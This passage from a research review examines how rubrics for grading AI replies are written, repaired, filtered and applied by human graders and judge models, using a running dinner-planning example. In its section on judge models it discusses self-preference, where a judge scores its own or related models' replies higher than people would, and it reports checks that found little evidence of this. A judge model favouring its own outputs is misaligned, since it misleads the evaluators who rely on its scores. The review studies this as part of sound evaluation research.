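Dixit and Hosseini advise benchmark authors to write separate criteria, but acknowledge that an author may have intended "at least one". That wording would be right for "The reply suggests fish, risotto or a lentil dish", because splitting the criterion would penalise a reply for suggesting only one dinner. The audit didn't test whether the other seven faults change scores.

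### Rubrics written by people and by models

Qi and colleagues also compared the faults in human-written and model-written rubrics:

| Fault | Human-written rubrics | Model-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Ungrounded | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | 63.2% | 20.0% |
| Missing criteria | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Hackable | 0.0% | 13.3% |
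| Low signal | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Redundant | 26.3% | 23.3% |

The model-written rubrics were more often vague, and the human-written ones more often demanded something unnecessary. Judging by the percentages, the samples were small, with about 19 human-written rubrics and 30 model-written ones. The two groups also came from different tasks, which could explain some of the differences.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) compared the two kinds of rubric on the same tasks. Its benchmark has 1,147 pairs of replies, each labelled with the one people preferred. The researchers chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse reply was longer, better formatted or more confident.

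Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the replies. A senior reviewer merged their lists and removed anything subjective or inessential. Judge models then chose the better reply with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human-written one. Four of the seven judges did as follows:

| Judge model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
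|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Guessing would be right half the time. All seven judges were less accurate with their own rubrics than with the human-written ones, by 22 to 28 percentage points. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, and newer models may write better rubrics.

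Sampling more rubrics didn't improve GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, which was 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human-written criteria per request and 85.3% with up to eight.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria from five automatic methods with the human-written ones. The methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human criterion. The researchers call these unmatched criteria "hallucinated", but some may have been reasonable additions. Three methods produced 13 to 15 criteria per request, while most human rubrics had four to six, so many of the extra criteria were bound to go unmatched.

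The models' rubrics often missed requirements that the request left unstated. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the reply to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a reply that had assumed 3%. The gap between the models' rubrics and the human ones was largest on safety requests. With one method, Gemini 3 Flash was right on 25.3% of these requests using its own rubrics and 91.3% using the human ones.

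RubricBench seems to contradict RIFT about whether humans or models write more rigid rubrics. In a sample of its criteria, 13.7% of the model-written ones were strict but unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of the human-written ones. The RubricBench annotators had instructions to include only essential requirements, and a reviewer checked their work. Human rubrics written without those safeguards may well be more rigid.

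Neither comparison involved a user history. Without one, a rubric writer might know to ask for a missing interest rate but wouldn't know that Ines now eats fish, so a personalised rubric isn't reliable just because a person wrote it.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

Some faults are easier to see after several models have attempted the task. Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, developed a repair method based on this idea and tested it on spreadsheets:

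1. Models attempt the task, ideally in different ways.
2. A judge model grades each attempt on every criterion and gives evidence for each verdict.
3. Another model compares the attempts. It looks for criteria that good attempts fail, differences that no criterion covers, criteria that get the same verdict every time, and criteria too vague to apply.
4. A model rewrites, adds, merges or removes criteria.
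5. The judge grades attempts with the new rubric, and the process repeats until the rubric passes or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

In the researchers' invented example, a user asks for a column of totals. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in the numbers. Both show the right totals, but only the formulas will update if the figures change. A rubric that checks only the totals gives both the same score. Comparing the two attempts reveals the missing criterion.

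Two attempts at answering Ines might both suggest baked trout, with one recipe taking 20 minutes and the other two hours. Comparing them would show that the rubric ignores cooking time, but not whether Ines cares about it. To find that out, the evaluator would have to check her history or ask her.

The finished rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong outputs on 259 spreadsheet tasks, while simple rubrics written by the same model passed 42.6%. An output counted as wrong if fewer than 80% of the relevant cells matched the reference solution.

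This improvement doesn't show that the repair loop works. The model that drafted RubricCraft's rubrics could see how the reference solution changed the spreadsheet, while the writer of the simple rubrics could not. The drafts did about as well before any repairs, and this version used only one attempt per task.

Hasanbeig and colleagues then repaired the drafts using attempts from three families of models. This changed 29 rubrics, including 20 that the single-attempt version had left unchanged. AI reviewers examined 19 of those 20 and judged that 11 repairs were improvements, four were harmful and four made no real difference. The reviewers also found that the reference solution was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks.

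One harmful repair made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. The same could happen with Ines if every attempt assumed that she doesn't eat fish, because comparing the attempts wouldn't reveal the error.

### Writing bad replies to find gaps

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, look for gaps by having a model write replies that might do well on the rubric despite having flaws. Their method works as follows:

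1. A model drafts five rubrics. The method keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's replies from a weak model's.
2. The model adds useful criteria from the other drafts and covers any explicit demands that the rubric missed.
3. It writes deliberately bad replies that the rubric might overlook. A reviewer model, which sees the task and one reply but not the rubric, lists the reply's defects. Any defects the rubric doesn't cover become new criteria.
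4. It writes a reply intended to meet every criterion. The reviewer lists what is still missing, and these omissions also become criteria.
5. It removes criteria that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong one, and criteria that a weak or evasive reply could easily meet.

If Ines's rubric had no line about peanuts, step 3 might produce the tofu noodles in peanut sauce, and they would get full marks. The reviewer would see nothing wrong with them unless the task included Ines's allergy.

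To test the method, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked replies from eight models, once with the generated rubrics and once with rubrics written by experts. Across four benchmarks, the average correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.364 for the selected drafts to 0.408 after one round of repairs and 0.428 after two. The deliberately bad replies produced the largest single gain in the first round, from 0.362 to 0.388.

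Even after repair, the rubrics favoured the reply that humans chose in only 59.8% of the RubricBench pairs where the two replies' scores clearly differed.

The benchmark closest to Ines's request covers shopping, food, gaming and DIY. The correlation there fell from 0.376 to 0.354 after the first round of removals, then rose to 0.385 after the second. With only 80 tasks, these changes could easily be due to chance.

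Removing criteria that evasive replies can meet is risky when the criteria concern safety. In one example, a user's friend has eaten peanuts and is struggling to breathe, and the user asks whether over-the-counter medicine will be enough. Rubricon removed criteria that prohibited giving advice that could increase the danger and saying the friend could safely stay at home. The correlation with the physicians' ranking rose from 0.420 to 0.925 after this round of removals, though this covered only eight replies.

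Rubricon gives positive points for every criterion, so these warnings would have rewarded replies that said almost nothing, as would a point for containing no peanuts. Rubricon might well remove a peanut criterion from Ines's rubric too. A hard check avoids this problem.

The researchers also tried turning differences from an expert's reply into criteria, but these criteria were too rigid. If the expert had suggested trout for Ines, a good risotto could have lost points. The researchers recommend that experts always review the finished rubrics.

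### Removing criteria that judges disagree about

Another approach is to have several judge models apply each criterion, and to remove the criteria on which they disagree. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a test of financial reports, does this very strictly, keeping a criterion only if three judges give the same verdict on each of ten reports.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalibratedRubric* that this rule also removes many sound criteria. If each judge makes independent mistakes on 4.5% of verdicts, the rule keeps only about a quarter of criteria, however clear they are.

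Their own method allows some disagreement. It counts the replies on which all the judges agree and calculates a score for each criterion:

score = (1 + replies with full agreement) / (2 + all replies)

If three judges apply one of Ines's criteria to ten replies and all agree on nine of them, the score is 10/12, or about 0.83, so the criterion passes a cut-off of 0.80. If they all agree on only eight, the score is 9/12, or 0.75, and the method removes the criterion. The method needs at least three judges.

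At this cut-off, the method kept 286 of 624 criteria for one set of financial tasks and 81 of 195 for another. Kappa rose from 0.85 to 0.97 on the first set and from 0.88 to 0.97 on the second, but it measured agreement with another model's verdicts. On a set of legal tasks, kappa for agreement with human verdicts rose from 0.604 to 0.743.

The method removed criteria on which the judges disagreed and then measured agreement on the rest, so these gains don't mean that the judges improved. The method also can't add anything the original rubric missed, such as Ines's allergy.

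### Could the filter remove what matters most?

Ines may care more about whether a recipe would feel manageable after a long day than about whether the reply names a specific dish. Judges will probably agree less about whether a recipe feels manageable, so a filter that removes criteria with low agreement is more likely to remove that one.

*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), which compares two ways of answering questions about research papers, reports that judges agreed most on the most concrete of four criteria, while agreement on the most holistic one was close to zero. The comparison used only 26 answers.

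Judges can also disagree about a clear criterion. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a rubric that required a reply to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. One reply said that overriding the refusal could be justified, yet the judges gave it very different ratings. The paper attributes this to differences in strictness. A filter that removes criteria on which judges disagree might remove this one, even though the problem was a lenient judge.

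Filters that remove criteria for being too easy create a similar risk. *Prosa* (2026), a test based on real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, removes any criterion that all 16 tested models meet. If none of them suggested peanuts to Ines, this filter would remove the check for peanuts, and the rubric would not penalise a later model that did suggest them. RubricCraft instead treats identical verdicts as a reason to review a criterion, because every attempt may have met an essential safety requirement.

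The strongest evidence for agreement filters is the rise in kappa on the legal tasks, which suggests that the judges could apply the remaining criteria more like people do. But agreement among the judges poorly predicted which individual criteria matched the human verdicts (correlation 0.127). Chen and colleagues also don't show whether the removed criteria were important.

When disputed criteria are rewritten, the rubric still covers their subject, but Han and Kim found that rewriting could make judges agree more with each other without bringing their judgments closer to people's.

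None of these studies filtered rubrics written for a particular user and then asked that user what was missing, so it is still unknown how much personal detail a filter removes. An evaluator can reduce the risk by consulting the user when judges disagree. For example, if they disagree about whether a recipe is "manageable", Ines might explain that she means one pan and less than 40 minutes, which they could check.

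## How consistently people apply a rubric

Suppose two people use Ines's rubric to grade the same reply, which suggests mushroom risotto for two, made with chicken stock. The rubric's second line requires that the main dish contain no meat. After reading that line carefully, one grader fails the reply because the stock comes from chicken, and the other passes it because there are no pieces of meat in the dish.

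This sort of disagreement is much less common when a rubric works almost like an answer key than when people grade advice. *BLUEX v2* (2026) applies yes-or-no criteria to written answers for Brazilian university entrance exams. Two reviewers gave the same verdict on 94.5% of 200 criteria, with a kappa of 0.82. That is close to the 94.4% match rate in OpenAI's check of its short factual answers, although the third person in that check answered questions instead of grading replies.

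### Physicians grading medical advice

HealthBench is a test of medical advice from AI systems. Physicians read a conversation and an AI reply, then judged whether the reply met a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, which 186 physicians gave on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one of 34 shared criteria.

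Physicians in HealthBench disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians giving unrelated verdicts at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. This gives a kappa of a little under 0.4, less than half the figure for the exam answers. The exam figures imply that one verdict made up about four-fifths of the total, much as in HealthBench, so the gap doesn't come from one verdict being much more common in one of the tests.

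Borgohain and Mariathas then split the variation in verdicts into three parts:

| Source of variation | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 2.4% | Some physicians say "met" more often than others, whatever they are grading |
| The criterion | 15.8% | Replies meet some criteria more often than others |
| The remainder | 81.8% | Everything else, including the particular reply and how a particular physician read it |

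The small share for physicians means that few were unusually strict or lenient. Removing the verdicts of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so dismissing harsh graders would do little to reduce disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas describe the remainder as noise in physicians' judgement, but some of it must come from real differences between replies. If one reply tells a patient to call an ambulance and another doesn't, two physicians may both correctly mark the first "met" and the second "not met". This adds to the variation in verdicts even though the physicians agree.

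A rough calculation separates disagreement between physicians from differences between replies. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance between two graders of the same case is half their disagreement rate, so about 0.11 here. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement accounts for about 60% of it. Nearly all of that 60% falls within the 81.8% remainder. The rest of the remainder, a little over 20% of the total variance, comes from differences between replies that the physicians agreed about.

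The criterion also explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in physicians' disagreement, depending on the method. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone won't do much to raise agreement. That may be too pessimistic, because all 34 criteria came from the same benchmark, so the comparison can't show how much worse agreement would have been with a badly written rubric.

Physicians disagreed more often about borderline replies. They disagreed on 38.5% of cases in the group with the lowest pass rates, and on only 1.9% in the group that passed almost every time. Part of this pattern is inevitable, since a reply can pass almost every time only if physicians almost always agree about it. Only a small effect remained in a version of the analysis that reduces this circularity.

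### When information is missing

In a separate exercise, physicians had classified some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. This produced the most useful result for anyone who grades personalised replies:

| Kind of uncertainty | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Information was missing or ambiguous | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only the medicine itself was uncertain | 2,376 | 13.4% |
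| Neither | 2,730 | 13.2% |

The difficulty of the medicine made almost no difference to how often physicians agreed. Perhaps they can agree that a reply describes weak evidence fairly, even if nobody knows which treatment works best. But when a patient has left out something important, one physician may want the reply to ask for it, while another may accept general advice with a caveat.

If physicians had disagreed about the conversations with missing information only as often as they did about the others, the disagreement rate across all three groups would have been about 13% instead of 19%. This estimate assumes that the missing information caused the extra disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also point out that the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians still agreed on 72% of cases with missing information, so knowing that information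 is missing doesn't help much in predicting which cases they will disagree on.

Missing facts about a user may have the same effect, but this is an inference since HealthBench's physicians weren't checking replies against any user's history. The closest parallel in Ines's case is that nobody knows what her sister eats, so graders could reasonably disagree about whether the assistant should ask or just suggest a dish.

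A grader may also lack a fact that the evaluator has. Someone who hasn't seen Ines's message from the spring might mark down a response that suggests baked trout because they read in an older message that she is a vegetarian. This problem is easier to fix, because the evaluator can attach the newer message to the criterion.

The HealthBench data have two other limits. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, so most disagreements had no majority to settle them. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot show whether two physicians who disagreed held different views or whether one of them would have changed their mind the next day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at breast biopsies a second time. For one borderline diagnosis, they repeated their earlier verdict only 53% of the time.

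### Agreement depends on what people are judging

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked experts to compare research reports written by AI systems. For each of 5,651 pairs, three experts from a pool of 16 read both reports and chose the better one overall. They weren't applying a rubric, so the results show how far people agree on quality before anyone writes down criteria.

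The experts' overall Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, but it varied by topic. The last column gives the approximate percentage agreement for each kappa, assuming experts chose the left-hand and right-hand reports equally often.

| Topic | Fleiss' kappa | Approximate agreement between two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% |
| All topics | 0.428 | 71% |
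| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% |

Lv and colleagues attribute the pattern to some topics being easier to verify than others. That is plausible, but the differences are modest. Experts agreed on about three-quarters of the legal pairs and two-thirds of the arts pairs, while chance alone would produce agreement on half. The researchers also made the pairs difficult on purpose by keeping only the two best reports for each question. Agreement would probably have been higher if one report had been plainly bad.

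Ines's dinner belongs under daily life, near the bottom of the table. Her rubric might still be easier to apply than these figures suggest, because checking "The reply plans for two people" depends much less on taste than answering "Which report is better?"

Breaking a judgement into criteria doesn't always make graders more consistent. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters graded students' written answers to online research tasks and agreed more on an overall score than on the separate criteria. Agreement was at least tentatively acceptable for 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and only 5 of 31 in economics. Two graders can evidently reach a similar overall score while disagreeing about what was good or bad in the answer. This is a problem for an evaluator who wants to use the separate verdicts to find out what an assistant is doing wrong.

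An average over many criteria can hide such differences. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how language models respond to people in crisis, three people judged the same 2,908 items as met or not met. Kappa was 0.640 when the researchers pooled all the verdicts, but only 0.434 when they calculated it separately for each quality and took the average. The pooled figure is higher partly because graders can raise it just by knowing that some criteria are nearly always met and others hardly ever are. The average is probably too low, because kappa can understate agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other. The three graders were unanimous on 75% of the items.

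In one set of results, style seems easier to judge than content. Rao and Callison-Burch built CHARM-100, a test of 100 chatbot conversations, and compared two sets of labels for 50 of them. Agreement (kappa) was 0.870 for how natural the reply sounded, 0.622 for factual accuracy, 0.565 for how specific it was and 0.506 for whether it was the right length.

However, these figures are weak evidence of how consistently people apply a rubric. A language model wrote the conversations, and the first set of labels comes from that process. Rao and Callison-Burch don't identify who or what produced the second set, and they warn against treating the comparison as a full measure of agreement between humans.

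The kappas for naturalness and specificity are weighted, so near misses lower them only a little, but the kappa for length is unweighted. The first two can therefore be compared with each other, but not directly with the kappa for length.

### What the author of a rubric doesn't write down

Even a careful rubric author can leave out something a grader needs. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held workshops with blind and partially sighted people in the UK and with people from the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The 27 participants discussed how AI-generated images should show objects from their own cultures, such as a guide cane or a traditional saree. The researchers turned these discussions into six rubrics. An image had to meet every criterion to pass.

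The researcher who had run the workshops and written the rubric then graded 50 new images of each object. A colleague who hadn't taken part in the workshops graded the same images. Their agreement ranged from 64% to 100%, but the high figures are less impressive because most of the images were poor. The last column shows how often a grader who rejected every image would have agreed with the researcher.

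| Object | Images the author passed | Colleague's agreement with the author | Agreement from rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 64% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 88% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 92% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 94% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 94% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 100% | 100% |

For the guide cane, the only object with a reasonable mix of good and bad images, the colleague did barely better than someone who rejected every image. For the braille notetaker, the colleague did slightly worse.

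Graders can agree on an all-or-nothing result while disagreeing about a criterion, as happened with the saree. One criterion was that the saree "must not contain heavy embellishments", and the two graders agreed on it for only 58% of images. Workshop participants had said that a decorated gold border was fine but extra decoration on the body of the saree was not. The author remembered this when grading, while the colleague had only the written criterion and took it to rule out all embellishment. They still agreed on the final result for 94% of the saree images, presumably because most of those images failed for other reasons too.

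The same thing could happen with Ines's risotto. If the person who wrote her rubric had read a message in which she turned down a soup made with chicken stock, they would know the risotto should fail. Another grader would have only the words "contains no meat". This gap is especially likely with personalised rubrics, because the writer may have read hundreds of messages to produce five lines.

Johnson and colleagues also left out criteria that the participants disagreed about, such as whether a guide cane could have red reflective tape. Even so, the participants had disagreed about 33% of the workshop images, with some finding them acceptable and others not. A group rubric has to ignore or settle such differences. Ines's rubric has an advantage because it only needs to represent her preferences.

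### What training, examples and more graders can repair

A small change of wording can settle some disagreements. One criterion for the guide cane said that its body "must have sections that are a white color". The colleague thought this meant at least two white sections, but the author meant that one was enough. Writing "at least one white section" would settle this disagreement, and "contains no meat or meat stock" would settle the one in Ines's case.

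A word like "heavy" is harder to define, and examples may work better than a longer definition. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving graders sample images, guidance on borderline cases and a chance to discuss their verdicts. They didn't test whether any of these would have raised agreement. An evaluator could add two example recipes to Ines's rubric, one that she found manageable and one that she didn't.

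Training helps graders learn the rules, but they can still disagree a great deal afterwards. In *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), two instructors graded each of 55 student research proposals on 36 criteria, and each of 110 student reviews of such proposals on 24 criteria. The instructors received written guidelines. One group also attended weekly sessions to discuss difficult cases, while the other watched a recorded training session and talked to experienced graders.

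| What the instructors graded | Agreement, with partial credit for near misses | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 79% | 0.20 |
| Reviews | 89% | 0.13 |

The alphas are very low partly because some criteria had the same score more than 90% of the time. But agreement did differ between criteria. It was 97% on form and structure and only 62% on methodology, where graders have to judge the substance of the proposal. There was no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped a lot even though these gaps remained.

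In one example, both instructors noticed that a proposal had no clear research question, but one gave it 1 point out of 2 and the other gave it 0. A rule for scoring a question that is only implied might have helped them agree. More practice at spotting faults wouldn't have, because both had already spotted this one.

Lv and colleagues also trained their experts to understand the task in the same way, without forcing them to share the same taste. Each expert had to match at least 80% of the agreed answers on 20 practice pairs, and the researchers kept testing them with hidden check questions. Two experts still agreed on only 71.4% of the real pairs.

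Adding graders works well against random mistakes. If three graders are each right 85% of the time and err independently, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. A third grader also breaks ties, which make up most of the disagreements in HealthBench.

Taking a majority vote doesn't help when graders make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose most people who read "contains no meat" would allow chicken stock. A majority of 20 graders would almost always pass the risotto, so the result would be highly repeatable but wrong, because Ines wouldn't eat it. Keeping the individual verdicts as well as the majority is useful because a split among the graders would at least show the evaluator that the line was unclear.

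## How reliably models apply a rubric

A model applying the criterion "The main dish contains no meat" has to decide whether chicken stock counts as meat, just as a person would. Evaluators usually leave such decisions to a judge model because people are too slow and expensive to grade thousands of replies. They may then have people check a sample of the model's verdicts.

### What happens in a judge call

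In GroupAssistBench, the judge model receives the request, the reply and a numbered list of criteria with their weights, but not the chat history. It returns true or false for each criterion, without a reason or a quotation, and a program calculates the score. If any verdict is missing, the program rejects the judge's output instead of counting that criterion as unmet.

Hu and colleagues tell the judge to mark a penalty criterion "true" when the reply commits the fault, even if the criterion is worded as a prohibition, and "false" when it is uncertain.

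The rule about prohibitions addresses a mistake that Han and Kim found when they tested their judges on some obviously good and bad replies before their main experiment. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply doesn't ask the user for more information, and the bad reply consisted entirely of such questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply should fail, but marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also marked it as met, without giving a reason. The same mistake on "No suggested dish contains peanuts" would pass a reply that suggests the noodles in peanut sauce.

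Judge calls also differ in how many criteria they include. Rao and Callison-Burch's software sends one criterion per call. *FinResearchBench II* puts all of a report's criteria, an average of 139, into a single call. When the researchers repeated a sample of these calls three times, 9% of the verdicts changed at least once. Verdicts were most stable on whether a report followed instructions and least stable on its insight.

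### Judges compared with people

Three people applied the GroupAssistBench rubrics to 180 replies, giving 1,152 verdicts each. The judge matched their majority on 89.3% of verdicts, and two people matched each other on 89.8%, on average. Hu and colleagues describe this as the same level of agreement, but the breakdown is less reassuring:

| Kind of criterion | Two people agree | Judge agrees with the majority | Share of criteria the majority marked "met" that the judge also marked "met" |
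|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a remembered fact | 85% | 86% | 67% |
| Does an essential part of the task | 88% | 89% | 80% |
| Adds an optional improvement | 86% | 86% | 70% |
| Commits a fault (penalty) | 99% | 95% | 100% |

The judge missed a third of the remembered facts that most of the three people grading found in the replies, typically because the reply paraphrased the fact. When applying penalties, it reported faults that people didn't see. Both kinds of error lower the score. The judge still ranked the three systems in the sample in the same order as each of the three people did.

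Comparing 89.3% with 89.8% also makes the judge look better than it should, because the first figure measures agreement with a majority vote and the second measures agreement between individuals. A majority vote is easier to match because it removes some individual mistakes.

Suppose three people are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two of them will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of verdicts, and the majority of the three will be right 97.2% of the time. A judge that is also right 90% of the time will match that majority on 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 87.8% of verdicts. The judge's agreement with the majority is therefore almost six points higher than the agreement between two people, even though the judge is no more accurate than any of them.

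The same reasoning gives a rough comparison between the GroupAssistBench judge and a person. If two people agree 89.8% of the time, each is right about 95% of the time, and a fourth person of the same ability would match the majority of the three on about 94% of verdicts. The judge is nearly five points below that, which implies that it makes about twice as many mistakes as a person. This estimate assumes that mistakes are independent, which they may not be. The judge does better when compared with one individual, since it matched the strictest of the three people on 91.5% of verdicts, more often than that person matched the other two.

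*FinResearchBench II* compares the judgments of three models and three financial analysts, each analyst with about ten years' experience, on the same 4,052 items. Each item paired a criterion with a report. The average kappa was 0.694 between one model and one analyst, and 0.622 between two analysts. This can happen if the models make fewer random errors than the analysts do.

The models' lead may be smaller than it looks. The reported percentage agreement was 84.8% between models and analysts and 81.1% between analysts. But the published counts show that the analysts were unanimous on 3,112 items. If all three judged every item, pairs of analysts must have agreed about 84.5% of the time, almost as often as models and analysts did.

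The paper also reports 98.7% agreement between the panel of three analysts and the panel of three models, but only on the 2,867 items where each panel was unanimous, which leaves out the hard cases. Across all items, the majority of the models matched the majority of the analysts 90.4% of the time.

### Judges agree more with people on checkable criteria

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured how much better a model can appear as a judge when its scores are compared with the average of several people's scores instead of one person's. Three people and five models graded each of 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On one rubric, the correlation between a model and a single person was 0.418, while the correlation between the same model and the average of all three people was 0.519. The correlation between two people was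 0.474, so the models appeared worse than people in the first comparison and better in the second.

The rubric in that example covers task quality, which graders can check against the requirements of the task. The other two cover whether the language is acceptable and whether the answer contains hallucinations, meaning invented content. Mukherjee and colleagues treat both as subjective. All the correlations below are between individuals:

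| Rubric | Two models | A model and a person | Two people | Model–person correlation as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

On the two subjective rubrics, the models agreed with each other about as much as people did, but much less with people. The models seem to share a standard that people don't. Several models might rate a recipe as manageable because it has numbered steps, when Ines mostly cares about the washing-up. Adding more models that share this standard wouldn't help. When Mukherjee and colleagues averaged the scores of several models, the result moved towards the models' shared standard rather than people's.

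For a fairer comparison, each of the three people was held out in turn, and that person and each model were compared with the average of the other two. The best model did slightly better than the held-out person on task quality, but no model did better on the subjective rubrics. Some of the five models, such as GPT-4, are now old, so newer judges may do better.

The gap was also wide on a second set of questions, about community health. When judges chose the better of two answers, the kappa was 0.445 between models and 0.128 between models and people. This set has no figure for agreement between people, so inconsistent human choices could explain part of the gap.

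Training three open models on human grades made their scores look more like people's, but taught them little about which answers people preferred. Before training, the models' scores had about a third of the spread of people's scores. After training, the spread was about the same, but the correlation with people's scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

### Rewriting the criteria that judges dispute

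When judges disagree about a criterion, an evaluator might reasonably suspect that its wording is unclear and rewrite it. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026 with 129,770 judge calls. Their five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The procedure had four steps:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the rubrics for three existing datasets into smaller criteria. HealthBench's 34 criteria stayed as they were, which made 75 in total.
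2. The judges applied these criteria to a fifth of the items, to show which ones caused the most disagreement.
3. The editor rewrote the 23 most disputed criteria, choosing no more than five and no more than half from any one rubric. It saw the items that had divided the judges, and the judges' reasons. Where possible, the researchers added examples that every judge had passed or failed.
4. The judges graded the remaining items with the original and rewritten rubrics, and the researchers compared the results with existing human grades.

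The editor never saw any human grades. As a control, it also rewrote 23 criteria chosen at random from those it hadn't selected. This helps show whether any improvement came from choosing the disputed criteria or from editing in general.

The table shows how agreement changed after the editor rewrote the disputed criteria. Agreement among judges is measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Each dataset measures agreement with people differently, so those figures show the direction of the change but can't be compared across datasets.

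| Dataset | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| USR (chat replies) | +0.027 | +0.005 |

Only the rise of 0.069 on SummEval met the standard that Han and Kim set in advance. Rewriting the random criteria there barely changed agreement among judges, so disagreement seems to be a good guide to which criteria judges read differently.

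The judges' grades still didn't agree more closely with those of the experts who had graded the summaries. Kendall's tau reflects how often two sets of grades put a pair of items in the same order, and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. It changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021), so the experiment could have missed a small improvement or decline.

Agreement with people was slightly higher after the random rewrites than after the targeted ones on all three datasets, though the differences could be due to chance.

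Han and Kim's explanation is that the editor can see that a criterion has two readings but can't tell which one people meant. If Ines's judges split over the risotto made with chicken stock, the editor might change the criterion to "The main dish contains no pieces of meat". The judges would then agree to pass the risotto, even though Ines wouldn't eat it. Han and Kim recommend using the judges' disagreements to find unclear criteria, and a few human grades or the original instructions to settle what those criteria mean.

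The HealthBench result is weaker evidence against rewriting because the editor changed only 5 of the 34 criteria, which affected 15% of the graded items, and none of the five had suitable examples to attach. Physicians also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match them.

### Favouring their own output

A judge model may show self-preference, scoring its own replies, or those of related models, higher than people would. A high score alone doesn't prove self-preference, because the replies may be better. Ho and colleagues found little self-preference in judges that compared replies with a stored answer, but a rubric usually leaves more room for interpretation.

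*FinResearchBench II* includes a partial check for whether judges favour systems from their own developer. Its judges were a GPT model, a Claude model and a Gemini model, and the reports they graded included some from ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers removed one judge at a time, reselected the criteria and recalculated the ranking. Without the Gemini judge, Gemini stayed third. Without the GPT judge, ChatGPT dropped one place, but it had been almost tied with the system that overtook it.

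This makes strong self-preference unlikely, but a small effect might not show up in a ranking. Gemini led the next system by 2.7 percentage points, so its own judge could have raised its score by a point or two without changing its rank.

GroupAssistBench's human check can't detect self-preference, because the judge is GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra wrote all 180 replies that people graded. The check therefore doesn't show whether the judge is harsher on replies from Claude or DeepSeek than on replies from GPT models. This matters less for comparisons between memory systems, because GPT-5.6-terra writes the replies for all of them.

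Related judges may also share grading tendencies. In Han and Kim's experiment, the three Claude judges agreed with each other more than three small judges from different companies did. On the news summaries, the average weighted kappa was 0.707 for the Claude judges and 0.578 for the mixed group. Model size could partly explain the difference, but a panel of related judges may provide less independent evidence than the number of judges suggests.

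### One overall score or separate verdicts

In 2025, Salemi and Zamani compared three ways of judging replies for LaMP-QA, using Qwen 2.5 models that are now old. People chose the better of two replies to each of 100 questions, and the researchers checked how often the judge scored the same reply higher. Scoring each aspect the asker wanted covered matched people's choices 73% of the time, more often than giving one overall score did. Both of these methods used the asker's full explanation.

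The third method was to show the judge both replies and ask which was better. When the researchers reversed the order of the replies, the judge changed its choice in 78% of cases. A judge choosing at random would change its choice half the time, so this judge was mostly responding to the order of the replies.

The size of the judge also made a large difference when it scored each aspect:

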